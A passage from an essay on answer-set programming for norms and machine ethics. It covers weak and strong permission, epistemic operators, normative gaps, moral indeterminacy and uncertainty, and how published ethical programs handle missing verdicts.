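If the colonel's policy lacks a preference, `-permitted(command)` is in only one of its two answer sets, so the program does not entail it. Taking command is therefore weakly compliant by the 2008 definition. An agent that may do anything weakly compliant would take command, even though one of the two applicable rules forbids it.

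Inclezan seems to overlook this when commenting on the theorem about strong and weak compliance. Inclezan writes that if conditions contain no permissions, an action must be either strongly compliant or underspecified. But the colonel's policy meets that requirement, and taking command is neither strongly compliant nor underspecified.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, define "does not entail" to mean that a literal appears in none of a program's answer sets. This is stronger than the usual meaning, which requires only one answer set without the literal. In terms of the operators, they replace `not K` with `not M`. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) repeats the 2008 definition without this change.

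| Status of the action | Weakly compliant if `not K -permitted(e)` | Weakly compliant if `not M -permitted(e)` |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted in every answer set | Yes | Yes |
| Underspecified | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Yes | No |
| Forbidden in every answer set | No | No |

Tummala and Inclezan replace the class of weakly compliant actions with "underspecified" actions, for which neither verdict is entailed. This class would include the colonel's case on the usual reading of entailment, but on their reading the case falls outside all their classes, as they point out.

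The difference does not affect their results, because they consider only policies with exactly one answer set per state, where K and M coincide. They justify this restriction by arguing that an ambiguous policy is usually badly designed. That is plausible when one author wrote all the rules and can add a preference, but less so when the conflicting norms come from different authorities that cannot overrule each other.

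### Strong and weak permission

Legal theorists distinguish between two kinds of permission. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define an act as strongly permitted if the norms explicitly permit it, and weakly permitted if they do not prohibit it. A strong permission often creates an exception. Australian law, for example, generally prohibits people from engaging in credit activities but permits licence holders to do so. A strong permission can also be useful before any prohibition exists, because it can prevent a later one from taking effect.

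In AOPL, an explicit rule for `permitted(e)` grants a strong permission. Weak compliance is close to weak permission, and both are hard to apply when norms conflict. If one norm requires an act, another forbids it, and nothing determines which takes priority, we might accept neither obligation. It is then unclear whether we should infer that the act is weakly permitted.

*Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori 2024) illustrates the question with the rescue ship Sea-Watch 3. In 2019 an Italian government decree banned the ship from rescuing migrants in the Italian contiguous zone. Maritime law requires a ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress. If a ship is permitted not to assist, it must alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area.

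Suppose a boat with migrants is in distress in that zone and the Sea-Watch 3 is nearby. One norm requires the ship to assist and another forbids it. If a weak permission not to assist follows from this conflict, the ship must keep clear; otherwise, it may stay. In the real case, an Italian court decided that maritime law took priority, but legal scholars continued to disagree about the right course of action.

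### Governatori's theorem

Governatori represents a conflict between obligations with two opposing defaults, and weak permission as the failure to derive the contrary obligation. For the ship, this gives

```
obl(assist) :- not obl(-assist).
obl(-assist) :- not obl(assist).
weak(assist) :- not obl(-assist).
weak(-assist) :- not obl(assist).
```

Inside the brackets, `-assist` stands for not assisting. The full program also makes every obligatory act strongly permitted, and its constraints ensure that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, or obligatory while its omission is strongly permitted. (The answer sets below leave out the strong permissions.)

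The theorem states that neither weak permission follows under the well-founded semantics or the sceptical stable semantics. The sceptical stable semantics accepts only what is in every answer set. Here there are two:

- {obl(assist), weak(assist)}
- {obl(-assist), weak(-assist)}

Each weak permission is missing from one of them, so neither follows.

The well-founded semantics gives a program a single model, in which each atom is undefined unless the rules determine that it is true or false. Deriving either obligation requires first establishing that the other fails. Neither failure can be established, so both obligations remain undefined, as do the weak permissions that depend on them. Governatori proves that evaluating the rules under this assignment yields the same assignment. Since it makes no atom true, no other model can make fewer atoms true.

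Governatori proves the same result for structured argumentation, in which rules form arguments that attack one another. Every act starts with an argument that it is weakly permitted, and any argument for the contrary obligation attacks it. In a conflict, each argument for weak permission has an attacker. The cautious "grounded" semantics accepts none of the arguments involved, and the stable semantics again gives two alternatives.

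Governatori concludes that these semantics cannot properly model deontic reasoning. This is a fair objection if a system needs to draw further conclusions from the failure of an obligation, as some legal applications do. But the theorem depends on where the negation applies. The condition `not obl(assist)` is evaluated in one answer set at a time, and in each of them one of the two obligations holds. The conflict is visible only when we compare the answer sets. The simple interview rule failed in Mike's case for the same reason.

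### Weak permission with K

Suppose we define weak permission by the absence of a *known* obligation to the contrary. We keep the two rules for obligations and replace the other two with

```
weak(assist) :- not K obl(-assist).
weak(-assist) :- not K obl(assist).
```

To find the world view, we guess a collection with two sets:

- {obl(assist), weak(assist), weak(-assist)}
- {obl(-assist), weak(assist), weak(-assist)}

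Each obligation is in only one of the two sets we guessed, so neither is known, and both `not K` conditions are true. Removing these conditions turns the two weak permissions into facts. The reduct's answer sets are then exactly the two sets we guessed, so the guess is a world view. It is the only one because the obligations do not depend on the weak permissions. Whatever we guess, the reduct has one answer set for each obligation, so neither obligation can be known.

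Both weak permissions now hold in every answer set, which reverses Governatori's result. We can add the rule about keeping clear:

`obl(keep_clear) :- weak(-assist).`

The ship must now keep clear in every answer set, including the one in which it must assist. The program does not encode that these two duties are incompatible, so it reports no problem. A captain who followed its output would leave people in distress because two legal norms contradict each other.

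The same `not K` conditions can also send the case to a person:

`ask_human :- not K obl(assist), not K obl(-assist).`

This rule also holds in every answer set. A programmer can therefore use `not K obl(assist)` either to permit a disputed omission or to refer it to somebody, and the solver accepts either rule. A program that contains both rules derives both the permission and the referral, so the software that carries out the decision has to wait for the answer to the referral before it acts on the permission.

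With `not M` in place of `not K`, a weak permission requires that no answer set contains the contrary obligation. The conflict then yields no weak permission at all. The three versions agree if there is no norm about assisting:

| Condition in the rule for `weak(-assist)` | No norm about assisting | Two conflicting norms |
|---|---|---|
| `not obl(assist)` | Holds in every answer set | Holds in one of two |
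| `not K obl(assist)` | Holds in every answer set | Holds in both |
| `not M obl(assist)` | Holds in every answer set | Holds in neither |

The version with M fits a system that may act when the norms don't address an action, but not when they conflict over it. A separate rule, `disputed :- M obl(assist), M obl(-assist).`, can then identify the conflicts for a person to resolve.

One more detail of Governatori's program affects the K version. Its constraints keep an obligation from occurring together with a strong permission to do the opposite, but they do not mention weak permission. It would be natural to extend them:

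```
:- obl(assist), weak(-assist).
:- obl(-assist), weak(assist).
```

These constraints eliminate both answer sets of the reduct, so the original world view disappears. Under the 1994 definition, two new world views replace it, `{{obl(assist), weak(assist)}}` and `{{obl(-assist), weak(-assist)}}`. In the first, the obligation to assist is known, so the rule for `weak(-assist)` is removed. The constraints then exclude the answer set with the opposite obligation. Neither weak permission holds in both world views, so neither follows, just as in Governatori's theorem. The answer to `ask_human` changes from yes to unknown, because each world view contains only one of the conflicting obligations.

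### Where other encodings put the negations

Other encodings of norms place the two negations differently. In 2012, Governatori and colleagues used defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion follows unless a rule of equal or greater strength opposes it. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, let the solver guess which norms hold, and they penalise bad guesses. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents norms as integrity constraints. The table shows how each encoding handles an act that no norm covers, and an act that one norm requires but an equally strong norm forbids.

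| Encoding | No norm about the act | Conflicting norms of equal strength |
|---|---|---|
| AOPL, with a permission against a prohibition | Underspecified | Ambiguous, with two answer sets |
| Governatori and colleagues | Doing and omitting it are weakly permitted | Doing and omitting it are weakly permitted |
| Hatschka and colleagues | Neither obligatory nor forbidden | Obligatory in some of the best answer sets, forbidden in the others |
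| *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* | Optional | No answer set |

In the 2012 defeasible logic example, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule takes priority, the logic proves neither obligation, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. Governatori's later theorem rules out this result for answer sets. Defeasible logic computes a single set of conclusions, so a failed proof works much like `not K`. One cannot tell from weak permission alone whether the norms conflict or do not address the action.

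Governatori and colleagues warn against using one obligation to cancel another when we only want a permission. Suppose a rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights, and we encode a "U-turn permitted" sign as an obligation to make a U-turn. If the sign's rule takes priority, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn. Governatori and colleagues therefore add separate rules for strong permission, which can block a prohibition without creating a duty. Doing something and not doing it can then both be permitted without conflict. This is consistent with AOPL, where `-permitted(e)` prohibits doing e and has no connection with a permission to omit it.

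Hatschka and colleagues use strong negation in a way that gives it a different meaning. The core of their encoding includes these rules, where O stands for "obligatory" and F for "forbidden":

```
O(X) or -O(X) :- act(X).
F(X) or -F(X) :- act(X).
```

Weak constraints then attach a small penalty to each obligation and each prohibition, and the solver keeps the answer sets with the lowest total penalty. Each norm in the policy becomes a weak constraint with a larger penalty for leaving out the obligation or prohibition. If the policy has no norm about an act, every remaining answer set contains `-O(X)` and `-F(X)`. On a blank record, `-F(disclose)` therefore holds without any support. The penalties act as a closed-world assumption that acts are free by default, so no query about what is forbidden returns "unknown" merely because the record is blank.

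The penalties have levels, which helps when one duty outweighs another. In a dilemma that goes back to Plato, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues give the duty to help the child a higher level, and the only remaining answer set contains that duty. If both duties had the same weight and level, the solver would keep answer sets for each, and the software would have to compare them before acting.

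Pedro Cabalar and others designed deontic equilibrium logic, which extends Pearce's equilibrium logic with predicates for norms. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. According to *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Cabalar's group weakens this axiom by adding conditions with default negation, so a conflict between norms does not always make the program inconsistent.

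In the encoding of *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, the atom p means that the act takes place, and strong negation means that it does not. Default negation takes the place of a negation in front of "obligatory". The three kinds of norm become constraints:

| Norm | Constraint |
|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p.` |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p.` |
| p is permitted | `:- -p.` |

An obligation written as a constraint can only eliminate answer sets, so it never makes the program derive that somebody fulfilled it. An exception adds a condition so that the constraint doesn't apply when the exception holds. For example, a ban on eating with one's fingers, except when the meal is asparagus, is `:- not -fingers, not asparagus.` Without such a condition, the Sea-Watch 3's two duties become `:- not assist.` and `:- not -assist.`, and no answer set can satisfy both.

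Permissions are the weak point of this encoding. The constraint `:- -p.` excludes every answer set in which the act definitely does not take place. If the robot is permitted to disclose the diagnosis and the program derives that it did not, the program has no answer set, even though nobody has broken a rule.

In this encoding, the conditions `not p, not -p` mean that an act is optional, or neither obligatory nor forbidden. In the care robot's program, the same conditions applied to `permitted(disclose)` meant that the verdict was unknown, and they made the robot ask. A programmer who combines rules from both approaches has to keep the atoms for acts separate from the atoms for verdicts. Otherwise the robot could treat an unanswered question about a patient's consent as a free choice.

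## What an unknown verdict says about morality

When the care robot's program returns "unknown" for `permitted(disclose)`, the cause may be in the patient's file, the hospital's policy or morality itself. At least six conditions can produce this result.

| Condition | Example | What the answer sets contain |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The patient's form is lost | No verdict, or differing verdicts |
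| The code has no norm for the case | No rule covers opening the curtains | No verdict |
| A term is vague | The sedated patient mumbled "I suppose so" | Depends on what staff enter |
| Norms conflict | A decree forbids a rescue that maritime law requires | Differing verdicts |
| The agent does not know a moral truth | The ethics committee has not worked out whether staff may deceive a dying patient | Whatever the committee's rules yield |
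| The moral question has no determinate answer | Two goods have no exact rate of exchange | Whatever the programmer's rules yield |

K and M separate these six conditions into only two patterns. In policies, these patterns correspond to the actions Inclezan calls ambiguous, where the policy's rules conflict, and underspecified, where the policy has a gap. Any finer distinction has to come from the rules themselves or from people who know the case.

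### Gaps in the facts, the code and the words

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave separate names to missing norms, missing facts and vague terms. Their *Normative Systems* (1971) treats a legal code as a system that links cases to solutions. A case here is a type of situation, such as "the patient has consented and has not refused". In Rodríguez's simplified definition, a *normative gap* is a case that the system links to no solution.

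The other two gaps arise when we try to match a particular patient to a case. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) explains that we can't do this in a *gap of knowledge* because we don't know enough facts, and in a *gap of recognition* because the concept is too vague.

A program can tell a normative gap from a gap of knowledge if we let it try out every way of completing the record. For Brit, the scholarship applicant with no grades on file, we add

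```
high(brit) or -high(brit).
fair(brit) or -fair(brit).
```

Every answer set now contains a verdict on Brit. Because she is a minority student, she is eligible if her grades are high or fair and ineligible if they are neither, so the only missing information is her grades. David's record is complete but still yields no verdict, so the gap is in the school's policy.

The same test gives a less obvious result for the care robot. We take its two original rules and a blank record, and add `consents or -consents.` and `refuses or -refuses.` There are three answer sets:

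- {consents, -refuses, permitted(disclose)}
- {-consents, refuses, -permitted(disclose)}
- {-consents, -refuses}

The combination of consent and refusal yields contradictory verdicts, so the solver drops it. The last answer set describes a patient who has neither consented nor refused, and the policy gives no verdict for that case. A blank record can therefore hide two gaps, a gap in the robot's knowledge and a normative gap in the policy. Learning that nobody asked the patient closes the first, but the second remains until someone asks the patient or extends the policy.

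Some legal theorists deny that normative gaps exist. Navarro (2018), in *The Uncertain Limits of Law*, describes Hans Kelsen's view that the law regulates all conduct because it "negatively" permits whatever it does not forbid. According to Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, Alchourrón and Bulygin proved that this principle can't show that every legal system is complete. They distinguish weak from strong permission. The principle is a tautology and supplies no solution if it refers to weak permission, but if it refers to strong permission, it is false of any code with a gap unless a legislator has enacted it as a further rule. Similarly, a programmer has to write a default to get from `not -permitted(e)` to `permitted(e)`.

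Navarro also objects that Kelsen's view lumps together very different kinds of unregulated conduct. The law leaves how people move their little fingers unregulated because nobody cares, and it leaves some private arrangements unregulated because lawmakers wanted people to decide for themselves. A program with no rule about either would return "unknown" for both.

Legal positivists hold that law consists of what legal institutions have made, so for them a gap in the code can be a gap in the law. The same claim is harder to make about morality, because a hospital's policy is an attempt to write down part of what is right, and an act the committee never considered may still be wrong. An "unknown" verdict doesn't show whether the committee missed a moral truth or the question has no answer.

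### Borderline cases and questions without an answer

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams uses two versions of a story to separate uncertainty from indeterminacy. At a party, you may have promised to vote for Mary as party president, and you now find Fred has much better policies. In one version, you can't remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk.

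If you have forgotten whether you promised to vote for Mary, you can ask someone who was there. If what you said was a borderline case of a promise, you already have all the evidence, and looking for more seems out of place. A program with the rule "vote for Mary if you promised" would return "unknown" in both cases, and the completion test would class both as missing facts.

Timothy Williamson's epistemicism would support that classification. On this theory, vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, because small changes in how people use a word would move them. A borderline promise then either is or isn't a promise, and you are uncertain about it in the ordinary way. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* argues that Alchourrón and Bulygin also took vagueness to be a lack of knowledge, which leaves little reason to distinguish gaps of recognition from gaps of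 knowledge. I think the distinction is still worth keeping in a hospital, since searching the archive won't show whether a mumbled "I suppose so" was consent.

Moral indeterminacy may have sources other than vague words. Williams imagines a donor choosing between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts. Even if the donor knows how much good each gift would do, there may be no fact about how much art is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough. Ruth Chang denies that such cases involve indeterminacy. But indeterminacy is hard to eliminate altogether. Taking a drop of someone's blood can be clearly permissible and taking all of it is clearly not, but no single drop seems to make the difference.

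A programmer can represent an indeterminate verdict as `permitted(a) or -permitted(a)`. Each answer set then stands for one way of drawing the line, and `K permitted(a)` means that the act is permitted wherever we draw it. Philosophers of language call this approach supervaluationism. But the two-forms program produces the same pattern of verdicts, and its answer sets stand for two possible histories, one of which happened. The code doesn't record this difference, though the programmer's comments might.

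How we classify the uncertainty behind an unknown verdict affects what an agent should do. Williams's *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (2017) outlines the attractive idea that we should maximise expected moral value in vague cases, and shows why the result depends on this classification. Suppose an outcome has value 1 if it meets some condition and 0 if it doesn't, and it is a borderline case. The alternative has value 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual and we split our confidence evenly, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so we should take the alternative. If the uncertainty is about morality, Williams thinks we should not average over it. The expected value is then either 1 or 0, and we can't tell which, so we don't know what to do.

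### From "not wrong" to "permitted"

The care robot's program writes a prohibition as `-permitted`, which makes "not permitted" and "forbidden" the same thing. Suppose we use a separate atom for wrongness and write a program with one line:

`-wrong(lie).`

The answer to `wrong(lie)` is no, but the answer to `permitted(lie)` is unknown. Strong negation connects an atom only with its own denial, so to derive a permission we need a bridging rule:

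`permitted(X) :- -wrong(X).`

This may look like a definition that the programmer forgot to include. Moral error theorists would reject it. They hold that moral judgements try to describe moral facts and that there are no such facts; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares their attitude to morality with an atheist's attitude to religion. On this view lying isn't wrong, but it isn't morally permitted either, because moral permission would be a moral fact too. We can write the theory as

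```
-wrong(X) :- act(X).
-permitted(X) :- act(X).
```

where `-permitted` now means only that the act lacks the property of being permitted. With `act(lie).` added, the program has one answer set, {act(lie), -wrong(lie), -permitted(lie)}. It therefore differs from the program of somebody with no opinion, which contains neither denial. If we also add the bridging rule, the error theorist's program has no answer set.

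Philosophers have made the same objection to error theory without using computers. *Why formal objections to the error theory fail* (Streumer and Wodak, 2021) sets it out as follows. If "lying is impermissible" is false, then lying is not impermissible. Every action is either permissible or impermissible, so lying is permissible. But according to error theory, that claim is also false.

Streumer and Wodak reply that "every action is permissible or impermissible" is a very general moral claim, not a truth of logic. Their analogy is a community that classifies every object as spiritually pure or impure. We can deny that a house is spiritually impure without concluding that it is spiritually pure, because we don't believe in either property. Likewise, a stone is not mortal, but that doesn't make it immortal.

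Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, are not convinced by the examples, since "implausible" does simply mean "not plausible". Their main complaint is that error theorists still need to explain what moral words mean. We normally tell "obligatory" and "permissible" apart by the conditions under which one is true and the other false, and error theorists can't do this if every such claim is always false. The program above has the same weakness, because it distinguishes `wrong` from `permitted` only as different strings of letters and doesn't explain what either means.

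A more recent reply still infers that an act is permissible if it is not wrong, but only in a weak sense of "permissible". Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, distinguishes killing in self-defence, which is permissible because something justifies it, from pouring a cup of coffee, which is permissible because there is no reason against it. Only the killing is strongly permitted in his sense. Error theorists can accept that every act is weakly permitted, because this only means that moral reasons are absent.

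In a program, Hamer's rule would be `weak(X) :- -wrong(X).`, with strong negation. Governatori's weak permission used default negation (`not`), which is adequate there because we can check whether a code contains a prohibition by reading it. But we can't tell whether there is any moral reason against an act from a list that may be incomplete.

### Not thinking it wrong and thinking it not wrong

Expressivists explain moral language by the attitudes it expresses. On a simple version, to think that murdering is wrong is to disapprove of murdering, and there need be no fact that the thought describes. Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, pointed out that this makes it easy to confuse accepting a negation with merely not accepting the original sentence. Schroeder (2008), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, lays the difficulty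 out with a man called Jon. If we let a world view represent Jon's opinions and read K as "Jon thinks that", the program has a formula for each of Schroeder's sentences:

| Jon's opinion | In terms of disapproval | In a program |
|---|---|---|
| Jon thinks murdering is wrong | He disapproves of murdering | `K wrong(murder)` |
| Jon does not think murdering is wrong | He does not disapprove of murdering | `not K wrong(murder)` |
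| Jon thinks murdering is not wrong | ? | `K -wrong(murder)` |
| Jon thinks not murdering is wrong | He disapproves of not murdering | `K wrong(omit(murder))` |

"Jon thinks murdering is wrong" can be negated in three places, but "Jon disapproves of murdering" can be negated in only two. Someone who has never considered the question neither thinks murdering is wrong nor thinks it is not wrong.

Schroeder proves that "not wrong" can't express disapproval of something else. The argument is easiest to follow with a harmless act such as whistling. To conflict with disapproval of whistling, "whistling is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of some *x* incompatible with whistling. Likewise, "not whistling is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of some *y* incompatible with not whistling. Anyone who does *x* isn't whistling and anyone who does *y* is, so *x* and *y* are incompatible,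 and the two sentences should conflict. But they don't, because whistling is optional.

Expressivists therefore tend to introduce a new attitude, tolerance, for "not wrong", and add that nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same thing. Schroeder objects that this assumes what they needed to explain. Believing that grass is green is inconsistent with believing that it isn't because the two beliefs are the same attitude towards incompatible contents. But tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes towards the same content, and expressivists have not yet explained why holding both would be inconsistent. He compares them to someone who believes in two unrelated properties, permissibility and impermissibility, and declares that nothing can have both.

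A solver does more or less what this speaker does when it translates `-wrong(murder)` into a new atom with a constraint. We could call the atom `tolerated(murder)` and write

`:- wrong(murder), tolerated(murder).`

and every query would get the same answer as before. The program thus has a place for the third negation and gets the pattern of consistency right, but it does so by stipulation. It would run identically for an expressivist and for someone who thinks that wrongness is a fact.

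Some philosophers think a stipulation of this kind is acceptable. In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder start from two basic attitudes, assent and dissent, and do not try to explain why they conflict. Accepting "not p" commits a person to dissent from p, whether p is about grass or murder. A separate rule, specific to "wrong", leads from assent to "murdering is wrong" to disapproval of murdering. They argue that every theory has to take some inconsistency as basic. Their account fits logic programs rather well, since strong negation also works the same way for trains and for wrongness, but someone would still have to add the connection between wrongness and disapproval.

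Faraci (2017), in *On Leaving Room for Doubt*, argues that we should be able to wonder coherently whether anything is right or wrong at all. We could not do so if "wrong" and "not wrong" both expressed a substantive moral stance, because every act must be one or the other. An error theorist can write `-wrong(lie)` only as a bare denial that lying is wrong, whereas an expressivist who reads it as tolerance of lying gives it more content.

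### Degrees of belief

K also doesn't represent degrees of confidence. Suppose one doctor is 95 per cent confident that disclosing the diagnosis is permissible and a colleague is 50 per cent confident. Neither doctor rules out either possibility, so `K permitted(disclose)` and `K -permitted(disclose)` are false for both. Counting answer sets doesn't recover the percentages, because the number of sets depends on how finely the programmer divides the possibilities.

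MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that there are norms for deciding under moral uncertainty, and that these depend on the nature of one's moral beliefs. If the rival moral views give values that we can compare, one natural rule is to maximise the expected value. Say that a permissible disclosure does 1 unit of good, a wrongful one does 10 units of harm, and silence counts as 0:

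0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5

The confident doctor should disclose and the colleague should not, although K gives the same result for both.

We can't fix this by letting K mean "at least 95 per cent likely". If two statements are true in every answer set, so is their conjunction, and the same goes for twenty. But twenty independent claims that are each 95 per cent likely have about a 36 per cent chance of all being true.

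The numbers matter less for the decision to ask somebody. If an ethics committee could settle the question for certain, the confident doctor's expected value would rise from 0.45 to 0.95 and the colleague's from 0 to 0.5, so both would gain 0.5 by asking. The equal gains are partly a coincidence, since a doctor who was 99 per cent confident would gain only 0.1. Still, the qualitative answer has the advantage that nobody has to make up a percentage, and a blank record is no reason to think permission is 50 per cent likely.

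### Acting in moral ignorance

Nearly everyone agrees that ignorance of ordinary facts can excuse a person. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) gives the example of Anne, who puts cyanide in Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar, and who may be blameless. The robot's missing consent form is also a matter of ordinary fact. Philosophers disagree about whether people are excused when they know the facts but are unsure or mistaken about whether the act is wrong.

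One dispute is about whether moral doubt should change what a person does. I think the best argument that it should is the comparison with factual risk. If you suspect that a white powder is cyanide, it is reckless to stir it into a drink, even if it is probably sugar. It seems similarly reckless to do something you think may well be gravely wrong when you could easily avoid it. On this view, moral doubt is a reason to ask before acting.

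Williams thinks that moral uncertainty should be set aside, and Brian Weatherson also argues against hedging between moral views, because of the motive behind it. A good doctor keeps a secret out of concern for the patient, whereas someone who hedges is concerned with their own chances of doing wrong. There can still be a reason to ask the patient. If patients are entitled to decide who hears their diagnosis, the doctor should ask them even when she has no doubts.

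The dispute over excuses concerns blame after the fact. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) holds that people who act from ignorance, including moral ignorance, are culpable only if they are culpable for the ignorance. This view appeals because it seems fair: if someone has thought carefully and still reached a false moral conclusion, it is hard to say what else we could have demanded of them. But Harman holds that many such people are blameworthy even though they have not mismanaged their beliefs. They may see that they are hurting someone and give it too little weight, which is itself a moral failing.

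The duty to ask is very important on Rosen's view, because a doctor who ignores an "unknown" on the screen has a weak claim to innocent ignorance. On Harman's view, even a doctor who consults a committee may still be to blame for accepting its bad advice. The two views differ most when a committee has deliberated carefully but written a false moral rule into the program. The robot then reports a definite verdict, and nothing prompts anyone on the ward to question it.

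## What existing programs do when no verdict follows

A program with strong negation can report that a verdict is unknown, but this has no effect unless another rule uses the report. Researchers have written answer-set programs about lying, runaway trains, drug trials, Robin Hood and nurses' shifts. Most of these programs treat a missing verdict as permission, and none includes a step for consulting a person. We can see this by deleting one fact from a published example and using the printed rules to work out what changes.

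### Permission by default

Suppose a murderer asks you where your friend is hiding. Immanuel Kant held that you must tell the truth even then, while Benjamin Constant thought that you owe the truth only to people who deserve it. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, wrote programs for both views. Shortened and with clearer names, the rules for Constant's view are

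```
principle(truth) :- not undeserving.
principle(lie) :- undeserving.
```

A questioner is undeserving if the worst consequence of telling the truth is worse than a lie. The program contains the fact that the truth would lead to a murder, so it recommends lying in every answer set. If we delete that fact, the program can't derive `undeserving`, and it recommends telling the murderer the truth. Trusting a questioner by default is fine in most conversations, but it could get your friend killed when this fact is missing.

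Ganascia also wrote an Aristotelian program, in which a person may do whatever is `not unjust`. Given only that lying and murder are both bad, half of its answer sets contain the lie and half contain the truth. A constraint rules out giving no answer. Ganascia breaks the tie by adding a line that ranks lying above murder, so the programmer decides in advance a moral question that the program had left open.

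*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) models a runaway train heading for five workmen. The agent can throw a switch that diverts the train towards one person on a side track, or push an onlooker off a bridge to stop it. The program applies the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with a bad effect only if the act itself is good or indifferent, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is at least as great. The solver has to choose one of the two acts, and a constraint removes any choice that the program derives to be impermissible. This leaves only throwing the switch, which agrees with most people's intuitions.

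The program calls an event indifferent under this rule:

`indifferent(E) :- not desirable(E), not undesirable(E).`

The care robot's `ask_human` rule has much the same form, but here the act passes the doctrine's first test when no verdict follows.

A missing number can also make an act permissible. As Berreby and colleagues point out, throwing the switch becomes impermissible if we swap the groups, so that one person is on the main track and five on the side track. Pushing the onlooker is still impermissible, so the program has no answer set. If we then delete the number of people on the side track, the program can't compare the two groups. It no longer derives that throwing the switch is impermissible, and in its only answer set the switch is thrown and the train goes onto the side track.

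The same group later built a larger framework with eight moral principles. In Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, each principle has its own rules for what is impermissible, followed by a rule such as

`per(conduct,A) :- act(A), not imp(conduct,A).`

This rule makes an act permissible under a code of conduct unless the program shows that it isn't. The example is a doctor with three experimental treatments. Of 100 patients who take Alpha, 15 recover, 20 die and 65 stay as they are. Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from the dead.

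The table gives the published verdicts, along with the verdicts on Alpha after we delete the line about its 20 deaths.

| Principle | Alpha | Alpha without the line on deaths | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Least bad worst outcome | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Benefits outweigh costs | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
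| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Code of conduct against killing | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kant's ban on using people as mere means | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

Three verdicts on Alpha change from forbidden to permitted because the program counts deaths as zero when none are reported, which is the wrong default for an untested drug.

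One version of the framework measures the good by whether an event respects people's rights, and it counts an event that affects people as good unless the program lists it as violating a right. Patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged therefore count in its favour. Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, ahead of 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, and becomes the utilitarian choice. If the programmer forgot the rule that killing violates the right to life, each death would also count as a benefit.

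The framework's principles often conflict. Four permit Beta and four forbid it, and such a split seems a good reason to consult someone. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) object in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* that the framework gives the agent no final decision in such cases. Berreby and colleagues had deliberately limited the framework to assessing acts and left open what the agent does with the assessment.

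Dyoub and colleagues' own program is for a customer-service chatbot. Companies' codes of ethics are too abstract to apply directly, so the program learns more specific rules from examples. A trainer types in customers' questions and possible answers, describes each answer with a few facts, and labels it unethical or not unethical. The first example advertises a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. From this single case, the software learns that every answer is unethical. The second example is an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, and the software narrows the rule to

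`unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_SupportEvidence(X).`

`not_SupportEvidence` is an ordinary atom that the trainer enters as a fact. Despite its name, it contains neither default nor strong negation. If we delete that fact from the weight-loss example, the rule no longer applies, and the chatbot no longer classifies the claim as unethical. If the rule's condition were `not supportEvidence(X)` instead, a claim that nobody had checked would count as unethical.

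The trainer has only two labels, so the software can't learn that some answers are unclear. People supply the moral judgements here, but only during training, before any customer has asked a question.

### Programs that close the gap afterwards

Two programs do use strong negation for their moral or legal verdicts, and then use other rules to remove the third answer.

*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) uses Robin Hood and his acquaintances as its agents. For Robin, giving to poor Paul is moral and taxing him is immoral, so the program derives `moralAction` for the gift and `-moralAction` for the tax. It derives neither for courting Marian, so up to this point it distinguishes all three cases.

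A second set of rules then ranks six ethical principles, which combine morality with what Robin wants and what he is able to do. Robin follows the highest-ranked principle that any available action satisfies, so he gives to Paul. If we delete the fact that Paul is poor, Robin has no action left that he knows to be moral. The choice should then fall to the next principle. Stealing from Prince John or Peter and courting Marian all satisfy it, and Robin wants to do all three.

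Robin also judges other people. Shortened, the rule is

`unethical(B) :- not ethical(B), done(B,Action,C).`

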